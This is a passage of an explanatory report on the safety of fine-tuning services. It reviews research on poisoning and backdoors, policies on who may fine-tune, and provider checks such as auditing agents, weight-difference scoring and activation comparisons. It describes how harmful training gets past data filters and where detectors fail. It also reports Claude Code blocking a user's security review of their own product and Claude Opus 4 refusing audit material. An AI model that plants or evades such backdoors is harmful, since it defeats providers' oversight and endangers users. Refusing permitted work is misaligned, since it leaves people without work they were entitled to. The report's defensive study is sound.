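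Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean examples to poisoned training data can strengthen the poison's effect. They trained Qwen3-8B on poisoned examples that had almost no effect by themselves: misaligned replies came to 6.7%, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When they replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones of a similar kind, keeping the dataset the same size, misaligned replies rose to 15.7% with the cue present and stayed at 4.5% under ordinary instructions. In a harmless version of the experiment, where the hidden behaviour was answering in German, the rate rose from 0% to 72.0% as they added clean examples.

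Their explanation is that if every training example contains both the task and the cue, the data doesn't show which of them goes with the odd behaviour, and the model tends to associate the behaviour with the task. A user who later asks about something else then never sees it. Clean examples show the same task without the cue or the behaviour, so only the cue can account for the difference. The behaviour can then appear in any conversation that contains the cue, whatever the task.

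An outsider who plants examples in a company's customer reviews needs no clean data of their own, because the company supplies it. The same examples can have almost no effect in one dataset and be harmful in another, so inspecting them separately from the rest of the file may not reveal the harm.

The experiments have clear limits. They cover only two small language models and a small image classifier, and the researchers created the poisoned examples themselves. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data. When the poisoned examples were mixed with maths problems instead, 6.0% of replies were misaligned, no more than with the poisoned examples alone. The 15.7% rate is also far below the rates that openly harmful training data can produce.

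Earlier studies disagree on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, however much clean data surrounded them. Rando and Tramèr (2023), working with preference data, found that a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. Results also depend on the type of backdoor. Earlier work had reported that a backdoor designed to carry over from one language to another worked nearly perfectly in larger models, but it failed completely when Li and colleagues tested it on models of 1 to 4 billion weights.

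## Four positions on who should be allowed to fine-tune

Since even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, a provider that sells fine-tuning has to decide whom to admit and what to check. Some people would admit almost everyone and use automated checks to catch abusers. Others would test each tuned model before it goes into use. More cautious people would admit only approved customers, or sell fine-tuning only for models that would be tolerably safe without safeguards. Sceptics reply that limits on closed models achieve little while anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it.

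Hardly anyone has defended any of these four positions as a complete policy for fine-tuning services. The researchers who want tests or tolerable models come closest. We have to infer the other positions from companies' rules, what they choose to sell, and arguments about related subjects, such as who may use AI for cybersecurity work.

### Broad access with automated checks

Thinking Machines, the company behind Tinker, makes the fullest case for letting customers retrain models in its essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The essay starts with knowledge that people can't easily write down, such as what a chef uses to work on a recipe or a shopkeeper uses to rearrange a display. This knowledge changes with experience and differs from one business to the next. The essay draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners fail because useful knowledge is scattered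 among the people who do the work. Thinking Machines believes a single model trained in one place has the same problem, however intelligent it is. It makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nobody holds hidden knowledge.

A shop could put some of its know-how into written instructions, which Google advises its customers to try first. Thinking Machines counters that instructions change a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. It adds that a model whose core behaviour could be changed by instructions would be less safe, because attackers could exploit this repeatedly. On this view, customers' values belong in the weights. The safety argument is weaker than the rest, because fine-tuning gives the power to remake a model to anyone who can open an account instead of anyone who can write a prompt. That is safer only if the provider knows its account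 holders or checks their fine-tuning jobs.

Thinking Machines also has a political objection to central control. A few companies now decide what values AI systems hold, and even a well-run company in that position becomes "a locus of power to be captured". Each lab uses its last flagship model to produce training data and scores for the next, so each generation inherits the same character, and every customer gets it. Thinking Machines would prefer many AIs from different places that disagree and compete.

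The company admits in the essay that customers can use the same power to make a model harmful. It promises research into safer models that leaves ownership with the customer, but it doesn't specify whom a provider should turn away or what a provider should check. The essay is more an argument for customisation than a policy on access, and the company earns money when customers customise models.

The commercial evidence also comes from Thinking Machines Lab, which reports that businesses have trained models that beat the leading general ones at tasks such as financial judgement, hardware design and audio analysis. Industries with strict security needs have shown strong interest, and the lab promises never to train on customers' content. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the strategy as a bet that companies would rather have a model they can adapt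 than the smartest general one.

OpenAI used to make much the same case. In April 2024, it predicted in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* that "the vast majority of organizations will develop customized models". A year later, according to the software company Tessl, it compared an untuned model to a shop-bought suit and fine-tuning to tailoring. OpenAI gave no safety reason for its withdrawal in 2026, and Tessl connects the decision with newer models that need less tuning, so the withdrawal doesn't put OpenAI on the restrictive side of this debate.

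The reliance on automated checks is clearest in OpenAI's general rules. OpenAI writes in its *Usage policies* (2026), "We assume the very best of our users." It used to be stricter. In 2021 it set detailed requirements case by case, and in 2022 it reviewed developers' applications. In October 2022 it let developers go ahead without waiting for approval, and in November it dropped registration and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Users who break the rules can lose access, but they can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake.

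OpenAI presumably reasons that advance checks delay every honest customer, while monitoring mostly affects the few who misbehave. It doesn't state this reasoning, and its rules cover all its services, so applying them to fine-tuning takes some inference.

Some of the best support for filters comes from people who want much tighter limits. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) wrote that a simple filter on the models' replies would have stopped their own attacks on closed models, but that no known method guarantees safety against more sophisticated attackers. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, showed that harmful training can get past a provider's data checks and urged stronger safeguards.

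### A test before each tuned model goes into use

A provider could also judge the result of the training. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) set themselves two requirements in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. The provider should catch a harmful job before it serves the tuned model, and it should not disturb legitimate customers unless they have accidentally damaged the model's safeguards. The provider could therefore hold back the furniture shop's model if the polite replies had weakened its refusals.

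The inspector in their scheme is an auditing agent, a language model with tools. It receives the training data, the base model and the tuned model, and works roughly as follows:

1. It reads individual examples and a summary of the whole dataset, and forms a guess about what the job might teach.
2. It puts the same questions to the base model and the tuned model, and compares the answers.
3. It runs a standard set of harmful requests, adapted to whatever looked suspicious in the data.
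4. It gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, with its reasons.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model separates what the customer's training changed from faults the model already had. The training data can contain clues to a backdoor that a safety test identical for every customer would miss.

The provider then chooses the score at which it refuses to serve a model. If it handles 10,000 harmless jobs a month, a 1% false positive rate would wrongly stop 100 of them, and a 5% rate would stop 500. A lower threshold catches more attackers but makes more honest customers wait, appeal or leave. Egler and colleagues report that honest training that slightly weakens a model's safety remains difficult for their auditor.

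In principle, testing the finished model can help against malicious customers, careless ones and outsiders who plant bad data, because it doesn't depend on what the customer intended or knew. But the results apply only to the version tested, so a customer who trains the model further would need to have it tested again.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has defended a related principle. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, and Adler objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of tuned models. Although he was happy with the update overall, he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025). His complaint concerned OpenAI's own testing duties, so it supports testing tuned models in general more than auditing every customer's fine-tuning job.

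### Only vetted customers, or only tolerable models

FAR.AI, the AI safety research organisation that published *Illusory Safety*, thinks developers should ignore a model's refusals when deciding whether to let people fine-tune it. Murphy and colleagues would "treat each fine-tunable model as the most dangerous possible version of that model". They call this version the model's evil twin, which has the same abilities and will use them for any purpose. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, published later in 2025, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues urged companies and policymakers to assume that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model also releases its evil twin.

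In practice, developers would test a model before and after safety training. They would attack it in many ways, including by fine-tuning, and then write a risk assessment that assumes the model will help with any request as well as it can. If a model that behaved this way would be too dangerous, the developer should not offer it for fine-tuning until somebody finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The rule applies to both closed and open-weight models.

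Murphy and colleagues base this position on an imbalance between attack and defence, since an attacker needs to find only one gap that the defender has failed to close. Institutions may also react too slowly, even where defence has the advantage in theory. They also worry that people who trust weak safeguards will take bigger risks. They acknowledged that, as of early 2025, models had contributed to real harm but people had plenty of other ways to cause the same harm. They expected the serious danger to come from later, more capable models.

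FAR.AI has also proposed a way to measure what a model's safeguards hold back. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* estimates a model's effective dangerous capability, E, like this:

E = A × C

A is the share of questions the model gets right on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. C is the share of dangerous biology requests it answers. The safety gap is the rise in E when researchers remove the safeguards.

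In a hypothetical example, a model that gets 70% of the questions right and answers 5% of the dangerous requests has an E of 0.035. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95%, E becomes 0.665. The gap of 0.63 measures how much the safeguards reduced E. Whether the evil twin is tolerable depends only on the 0.665, and the formula doesn't set an acceptable level. It also scores ignorant models too highly. One that guessed among four options and complied 95% of the time would still score about 0.24. Knowing the answers to test questions is also a long way from being able to make a weapon.

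*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could set out structured reasons for believing that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One type of reason is that the system is unable to cause one. FAR.AI in effect asks for this type of reason whenever people can tune a model, because it remains valid even after tuning has removed every refusal.

A developer that can't show this must defend its assumptions about who will use the system and how. One example in *Safety Cases* is the assumption that companies with fine-tuning access will obey the terms of service. A provider has some basis for that assumption if it has checked its customers' identities and purposes, but very little if it lets anyone open an account.

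Nobody seems to have argued at length that only vetted customers should be able to fine-tune, so this part of the position has to be drawn from company practice. Microsoft restricts access to reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions to its rules after reviewing the partner, the intended use, the safeguards and the partner's promises. Each exception covers only that partner and that use. In August 2026, OpenAI announced two levels of access to its cybersecurity models for approved defenders, according to its *Changelog*. The exceptions and the cybersecurity programme cover using models, not retraining them, but a provider could vet fine-tuning customers in the same way.

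Companies have also tended not to let customers fine-tune their strongest models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025), in November 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI offered fine-tuning only for older or smaller models, although Google offered it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI may have been acting out of caution, or they may have wanted to avoid the cost of training and serving large models, so their choices are weak evidence of what either company believes about safety.

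The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a less absolute view of safeguards than FAR.AI. It describes how a developer could have testers attack its safeguards, estimate the effort needed to get past them, and use that estimate to model how far the safeguards would deter real criminals. Under this method, a safeguard that takes an expert three weeks to defeat has some value because many people would give up, whereas under FAR.AI's assessment it would have none. AISI's method seems better suited to harms where delaying attackers or reducing their number makes a real difference, but FAR.AI's is easier to defend where a single success could be catastrophic.

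### The case that limits on closed models are pointless

Limits on a closed model can bind only the people who use it. Someone who wants help with a crime can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals without permission, so on this view the delays and paperwork fall mainly on honest customers. No one appears to have made this case in full about fine-tuning services.

A software engineer who blogs as techtipsy comes close, in a complaint about cybersecurity safeguards. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Code to look for security problems in a product the engineer controlled. Claude Code found one that needed a single-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic runs a verification programme for such cases, but by techtipsy's account, applicants wait several business days, hand over an identity document, give up any exemption from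 data retention, and may still be refused. Techtipsy objects that criminals don't need to ask for approval.

The same objections would apply to vetting for fine-tuning. A hospital or law firm that wants a custom model because its data is private would find losing a data exemption especially hard to accept.

The factual premise has better support than one engineer's experience. Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which counters terrorist use of the internet. His pilot tests, described in CTC Sentinel, a journal of the US military academy at West Point, found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models that people had altered to remove refusals. Nobody can recall such a model once it is public. But Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, also points out that the owner of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and see who is using it. Those powers are worth keeping if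 some attackers specifically want a closed model, so his work supports the sceptics' premise but not their conclusion.

Researchers have their own reasons to object to restrictions. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, observe that closed release makes it hard for outsiders to do important safety research. They propose giving researchers the minimum access they need through a controlled interface. Much of the evidence about fine-tuning risks exists because people with ordinary accounts could buy the service. Egler and colleagues, for example, made all their test models through OpenAI's public interface. OpenAI's rules now forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so researchers would need permission to repeat such work on its models even if the company reopened fine-tuning.

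Smaller developers have complained too. One participant in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that OpenAI's products no longer left any room for experimenting with machine learning. A single anonymous post shows annoyance but gives little evidence of how much the loss harmed anyone.

In January 2024, Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, that a fine-tuning service brings a closed model's risks close to those of an open one. OpenAI had maintained that its models were not high risk as long as the provider ruled out dangerous uses and took reasonable precautions. Henderson and his colleagues answered that customers can undo those precautions through the provider's own service. They advised policymakers to spend less effort on separating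 open models from closed ones, and more on overseeing how people use models, sharing information and reducing risks.

If open and closed models carry similar risks, a government could consistently restrict both or neither, but the similarity doesn't show which choice is right. The sceptics would restrict neither, whereas FAR.AI would hold both to the same demanding test.

### Which positions can be combined

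Broad access goes well with testing. Anyone could train a model, but the provider would serve it only after an audit. John Schulman, one of the three people who published the auditing agent, worked at Thinking Machines Lab at the time, so at least one person has been involved in both broad access and auditing. His involvement doesn't show that Tinker audits its customers' models. Auditing would be awkward there because customers can generate text from a model at any point during training, before there is a finished version to test. Such a provider would also have to monitor the generated text or audit the model at intervals during training.

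FAR.AI's test is also compatible with open access to weaker models. If a small model would do little harm with all its refusals removed, the provider could let anyone fine-tune it and reserve vetting and audits for models that fail the test. The furniture shop needs only a small model, so the restrictions might never affect it, while a company that wanted to fine-tune a model that has advanced knowledge of biology would have to explain why. Approved researchers could work with the restricted models through the kind of controlled access that Bucknall and Trager recommend.

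Even a committed sceptic has a reason to support some testing. Criminals can use open-weight models instead, but testing could still protect a shop that has weakened its own model by accident, and the strangers who talk to that model on the shop's website. It could also protect a company whose training data an outsider has poisoned.

The main disagreement is over powerful models that would be dangerous without their refusals. Supporters of broad access would sell fine-tuning for these models and rely on filters and monitoring. FAR.AI would not. Better audit results alone wouldn't help such a model pass FAR.AI's test, because the test assumes the model will answer everything.

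### The factual questions that divide them

People who agreed on the facts could still weigh freedom, privacy and catastrophe differently. But much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can address:

- **Can providers detect misuse?** Broad access depends on filters and monitoring that catch most abuse, and testing before release depends on audits that work at a tolerable false positive rate. If determined attackers regularly get through, the case for vetting grows stronger.
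- **Can providers make the training itself safe?** A method that let customers change a model's style and skills without touching its refusals would deal with most accidents. If it also withstood deliberate attack, FAR.AI would have much less reason to assume the worst.
- **What does personalisation add?** Thinking Machines says that real customisation has to reach the weights. If stored instructions and memory serve most customers nearly as well, limits on fine-tuning cost less. But memory, shared adapters and cloned voices also create dangers that an audit of training jobs would not catch.
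- **What do restrictions cost?** The answer depends on how many honest customers they delay or exclude, what those customers would have built, and how much safety research would stop.
- **Do open-weight models make restrictions pointless?** That turns on how far open models trail closed ones in the abilities that matter for serious harm, and on how many would-be attackers have the skill and hardware to retrain one themselves.

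## Can providers detect harmful fine-tuning?

Providers can catch openly harmful training jobs, but they miss many disguised ones. Egler and colleagues tested their auditing agent on harmful jobs that had got past OpenAI's defences. It caught 56.2% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. That detection rate is useful, but too low for a provider to rely on the agent alone.

A provider can check for harmful fine-tuning when the customer uploads data, after training but before anyone can use the tuned model, and while people are using it. The table shows the checks that four companies describe in their documents. They may run others that they don't publish.

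| Company | Uploaded data | Tuned model before release | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No check described in its tuning guide | Test in 13 categories that can block release | Automated and manual monitoring |
| Microsoft | Filter for four kinds of content that can stop the job | Simulated conversations that can block release | Filters that customers can adjust |
| Google | No check in its steps for starting a job | Optional evaluation that the customer designs | Filters and classifiers, sometimes with logging and human review |
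| Amazon | No check described for text | Automated tests that can fail a job, in older documentation | Classifiers, with storage and review for some models |

### Screening the uploaded data

Microsoft gives the clearest account of data screening in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Before training starts, an automatic check searches the file for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. The job fails if any content exceeds a severity threshold, which customers can't change. Microsoft tells the customer which kinds of content caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. The page covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, so Microsoft may treat newer ones differently.

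Checking only for violence, sex, hatred and self-harm can miss text about malware or fraud. In the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, refusals about these two topics were among those that fine-tuning weakened most.

Screening is still worth doing because it's cheap and happens before the provider has spent anything on training. It should stop the crudest jobs, such as the one Qi and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten openly harmful examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples, so that limit would not have stopped the job.

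More careful attackers can evade filters that check each training example separately. Davies and colleagues showed that individually harmless examples can together teach a model something harmful. A more accurate filter would not solve this, because it would correctly pass every example and the provider would still end up with a harmful model. To detect the attack, the provider has to consider what the whole file teaches.

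Other teams have found similar gaps in practice. In early 2025, Murphy and colleagues got the strongest fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer most harmful requests, even though OpenAI and Anthropic screened the training data. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

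Per-example screening also raises false alarms. Egler and colleagues ran their training files through OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels harmful text. It flagged nothing in most of the harmful files, but it flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary questions and answers, including a passage about why people fear death. In one harmful fine-tuning job, every flagged example was harmless. A provider that rejected any file with a flagged example would have turned away HelpSteer and accepted most of the attacks.

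### Standard tests before release

Testing the finished model avoids some of these problems, because it measures what the customer's training did. It also works for reinforcement fine-tuning, where the uploaded file reveals little.

After training ends, OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including threats, hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and advice on breaking the law. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model's release if it fails too many tests in any one category, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. OpenAI tells the customer which categories the model failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and looks for the same four kinds of content as in its data check. It doesn't charge for a training run that fails.

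It is unclear whether Amazon still tests tuned models. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions automated tests of a tuned model's answers and warns that customers may have to pay for fine-tuning jobs that fail the tests. The newer version for Amazon's European cloud does not mention tuned models. Amazon could have dropped the tests, moved them or stopped describing them. Google Cloud's instructions include an evaluation after training, but it is optional and the customer chooses what to measure.

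A standard test works well for careless customers such as the furniture shop. A few hundred harmful requests will probably reveal any weakened refusals, and the shop will learn from the failure message what to repair. But a malicious customer can use the same message to prepare another attempt.

These tests can also be inconsistent. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer who was training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis said the model had failed OpenAI's test. The customer then retrained with the same settings on an older dataset that had passed before, and that model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. We can't judge from one complaint how common such errors are, but it shows how a harmless business can lose a working model without changing anything.

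The more serious weakness is that a fixed test is unlikely to reproduce the conditions under which some tuned models misbehave. Egler and colleagues describe a model that gave harmful answers to 4% of requests in a standard test and 57% in a version of the test adapted to the model's training data.

### How the auditing agent works

The auditing agent can read training examples, query the base and tuned models, and use its other tools in any order. To summarise the whole file, it uses another model, which reads the examples in batches of 100 and copies out suspicious ones. A further pass combines the results. The agent's standard test is the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study, and it can change the instructions or the form of the requests. It can also write and run short Python programs.

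The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, given written instructions but no special training. The researchers kept the instructions general so that the agent would not look for particular attacks. They did not use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to process some of the material. A provider that wants to use its best model for this work may therefore need to relax that model's safeguards.

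The agent rates risk from 0 to 10, where scores up to 2 mean minimal risk and scores of 9 or 10 mean severe failures across many subjects.

The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, which they had run on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Two of the harmful jobs taught models to stop refusing requests when given particular instructions, two concealed harmful exchanges, one diluted harmful data, one relied on emergent misalignment, one added a backdoor, and one passed on another model's misbehaviour. The harmless jobs used everyday instructions, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The researchers chose the Kashmiri and teaching-code jobs as hard cases because unusual data can look suspicious.

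For each set of tools, the agent audited every job 20 times, making 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the share of audits of harmful jobs that reached the threshold at three false positive rates. The last column, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen audit of a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

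| Tools available | Caught at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Examples and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Examples, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Examples, questions, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
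| Examples, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Examples, questions, adapted test, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless because the agent didn't know what to ask. Reading examples from the data was the most useful single tool. It let the agent form a hypothesis about the job's purpose and test it on the tuned model, and in several audits the agent correctly explained what the attacker intended. When the attacker disguised the harmful content, the agent could sometimes learn the disguise from the examples and question the tuned model in the same form. The summary of the data helped the agent find harmful examples mixed in with many harmless ones, which it usually missed when it read only a few lines.

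### Why more tools did not always help

At a 1% false positive rate, adding the summary to the adapted test cut the detection rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding Python raised it to 56.2%. Python seems unlikely to have made that much difference to the agent's judgement.

This is partly because better tools also find faults in harmless fine-tuning jobs. The Kashmiri model sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. An agent that tailors its questions is also more likely to notice when training on everyday instructions has weakened a model's refusals. The agent gave the protein job high scores because it mistook the material for medical misinformation. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor could get even a harmless model to misbehave.

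Some of these "false positives" would be useful to a provider. If a customer's innocent training has weakened a model's safeguards, withholding the model may be right, even though accusing the customer of an attack would be wrong. Counting the withholding as the same error as the accusation makes the agent look worse at protecting the public than it is.

The rest of the explanation is that there were only 100 harmless audits, so a 1% false positive rate is a single audit. With all the tools in use and a threshold of 9, the agent caught 90 of the 160 harmful audits and flagged one harmless audit. With a threshold of 10, it flagged no harmless audits but caught only 10 harmful ones. The other 80 detections and the one false positive therefore all scored exactly 9. If that harmless audit had scored 8, the table would show 56.2% detection with no false positives.

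At a 5% false positive rate, the agent catches between 57.6% and 60.1% of attacks with each of the four sets of tools that combine examples, questions and a test of harmful requests. The more reliable finding is therefore that the agent catches somewhat more than half of these attacks if the provider accepts about five false alarms per hundred harmless jobs. The experiment doesn't show which of the larger sets of tools is best.

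It can't establish the false positive rate precisely either. Even if the 100 audits of harmless jobs were independent, one error would be consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 5%. The audits also covered only five jobs, each audited repeatedly. A real provider would receive medical, legal and military data, fiction, and many languages, any of which could cause the agent to make new kinds of errors.

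The detection rate has a similar problem, because it comes from eight published attacks. At the threshold of 9, the agent caught each of them at least once, but it did worst on the job that passed on another model's misbehaviour through innocent-looking data. The backdoored job received some of the highest scores, perhaps because Claude's training data described such backdoors. It would not have that advantage against new attacks. The researchers also expect attackers to write data that misleads the agent, although their attempts to distract it failed.

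### Repeating the audit

Scores varied between audits of the same model, so the researchers ran ten audits and gave the reports to a senior auditor, which could read the full records and investigate further before giving its own score. Using only training examples and questions, this method caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. The 49.4% result is probably a better guide for a provider than the headline 56.2%, because the method performs well without depending on one harmless job's score, though it too was tested on only 13 jobs.

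A single audit with those tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. Ten audits plus the senior auditor's work would cost roughly $10, or nearly a tenth of the price of the job. Small jobs can cost less than the audit itself. The ten-example job in 2023 cost less than 20 cents to train, so one audit would have cost at least five times as much. A provider could charge a minimum fee or absorb the cost, but it couldn't sensibly skip small jobs, because a small file can do as much damage as a large one.

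Detection also depends on which model is the auditor. With training examples and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, gave harmless jobs low scores but couldn't draw out the harmful behaviour. Newer models might do better than all three, but attackers can use newer models too.

### What happens when harmful jobs are rare

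A provider mostly needs to know how many of the jobs it flags are really harmful. That depends on how common harmful jobs are, as well as on the auditor:

P = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

P is the share of flagged jobs that are harmful, h is the share of all jobs that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The table applies the headline figures, d = 0.562 and f = 0.01, to 10,000 jobs.

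| Harmful jobs among 10,000 | Harmful jobs caught | Harmful jobs missed | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 6 | About 4 | About 100 | 5% |
| 100 | About 56 | About 44 | 99 | 36% |

In the first case, about 19 of every 20 flagged customers have done nothing wrong. Automatically closing their accounts would be unjust and would drive away business. Having people review the flagged jobs is more realistic. At an hour each, 106 jobs would take one reviewer just under three working weeks.

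None of the company documents above gives the share of training jobs that are harmful, so outsiders can't tell which row is closer to reality. The share probably depends on the model. One with advanced knowledge of biology would attract attackers who have no interest in a model without that knowledge.

A detection rate of 56.2% also offers less protection if attackers can try again. Suppose every attempt is equally hard to spot, and a caught attacker simply opens a new account. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 44% after one try, 68% after two and 82% after three. Detection is much more useful when being caught has consequences for the attacker, for example because identity checks make a second account hard to open.

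### Comparing a model before and after training

The agent could only ask questions and read the answers. A provider also has the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, so it can examine what training changed. Egler and colleagues suggested adding tools for this, and several teams developed them in 2026.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, use the weights alone. Their method, TRACE, starts with ΔW, the difference between the tuned weights and the base weights. For a LoRA adapter this is (α/r)BA. The researchers first train reference models from the same base model. Some learn to answer harmful requests, some learn to refuse them, and some learn harmless tasks such as maths and coding. The average change in the first group gives a typical harmful change, μ_C. The averages of the other two groups, weighted equally,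 give a typical harmless change, μ_N. TRACE then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the customer's change, with neither amount allowed to be negative:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

If the best match uses 0.2 of the harmful change and 0.6 of the harmless one, the score s is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A higher score means the customer's training resembles harmful training more closely. A score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the examples were harmful.

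The researchers tested TRACE on 760 tuned versions of four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights, varying the harmful share of the training data from 0% to 100%. Ranking the models by score put them in almost the same order as ranking them by harmful share, with correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. In a control experiment, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests, teaching one to answer them and the other to refuse. As the number of these requests grew, scores rose only for the models taught to answer. This is good evidence that TRACE detects what a model learnt to do and doesn't just react to dangerous subjects. The distinction matters because a provider could otherwise mistake a company training its model to refuse harmful requests for an attacker.

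TRACE separated harmful from harmless jobs with an AUROC between 0.911 and 1.000 in four tests. *CANARY* (2026), which checks for changes inside the model that a filter on its answers would miss, scored between 0.66 and 0.73 in the same comparison. The comparison may be unfair to the alternatives. One of them, an existing detector for malicious adapters, ranked harmless models as more suspicious than harmful ones in all four tests, so at least some of these tools were probably tested on problems they were not built for. Oddly, TRACE did worst on the data most like its reference data.

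A bigger concern is that the harmful training data consisted of openly harmful questions and answers, which an ordinary filter would have a reasonable chance of catching. TRACE's results therefore can't be compared with the auditing agent's 56.2%, which came from jobs chosen because they evade filters. Testing TRACE on the same eight jobs would be far more informative.

Bao and colleagues also found that the score depends mainly on the harmful share of the data and much less on the number of harmful examples. This could be a weakness when a dataset is poisoned. If about 250 planted documents are enough to create a backdoor in a dataset of any size, as Souly and colleagues found, an attack might still work when the harmful share, and therefore the score, is very small. TRACE could still distinguish 10% harmful data from none quite reliably with four to eight reference models of each kind.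 A provider would have to train these reference models for every base model it offers, which is affordable if it offers only a few.

### Reading the changes inside a model

Other methods compare the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) translates the average difference into words, either by checking which words it makes more probable or by inserting it into the model during a neutral prompt and recording the output. Narrow training shifts activations even on unrelated text, so an inspector can learn what the training was about without guessing which questions would reveal it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies this approach to backdoors and adds a step that estimates how the difference will affect the model's later layers, and so its output.

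*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the base and tuned models give to possible next words. A tuned model can write the same sentence as its base model while giving slightly more probability to words from its training. Collected over many texts, these shifts revealed the purpose of the training even when the relevant examples were mixed with ordinary-looking data. The method was also better than an earlier one at finding hidden objectives. It would suit an auditing agent, which could use the list of unexpectedly favoured words to decide what to ask the model.

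All of these methods detect changes in a model, but customers pay for fine-tuning because they want changes. The furniture shop's model, for example, should give more probability to words about oak and delivery dates. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compared answers from base and tuned models to look for poisoned tasks, and its second stage sometimes flagged words that the model had learned from legitimate training. The method also needed a list of tasks to check, and it failed to identify most of the poisoned models when the list omitted the poisoned task.

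*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one way to help separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of unfamiliar text, using sparse autoencoders to find the features that training added. Researchers train the autoencoder in stages on different combinations of the original and tuned models with the original and tuning data. A feature that appears only when the tuned model reads the tuning data probably came from the training. Someone still has to decide whether that feature is harmful.

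*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. The reference model picks up the harmless effects of the customer's training, but it can't learn a hidden behaviour that never appears in that text. The two models therefore differ very little on ordinary requests and sharply when the hidden behaviour starts. Building the reference model takes about as much compute as a short training job. Because the sharp difference appears only on inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour, a provider might learn more by running the comparison while people use the model than by running it once before release.

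Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving workable, and that monitors based on it already ran in production. But Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, did not think these tools were reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement covers Anthropic's tools in general. Training jobs by unknown customers are a harder case than most because some of those customers will try to fool the monitor.

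### Monitoring the tuned model in use

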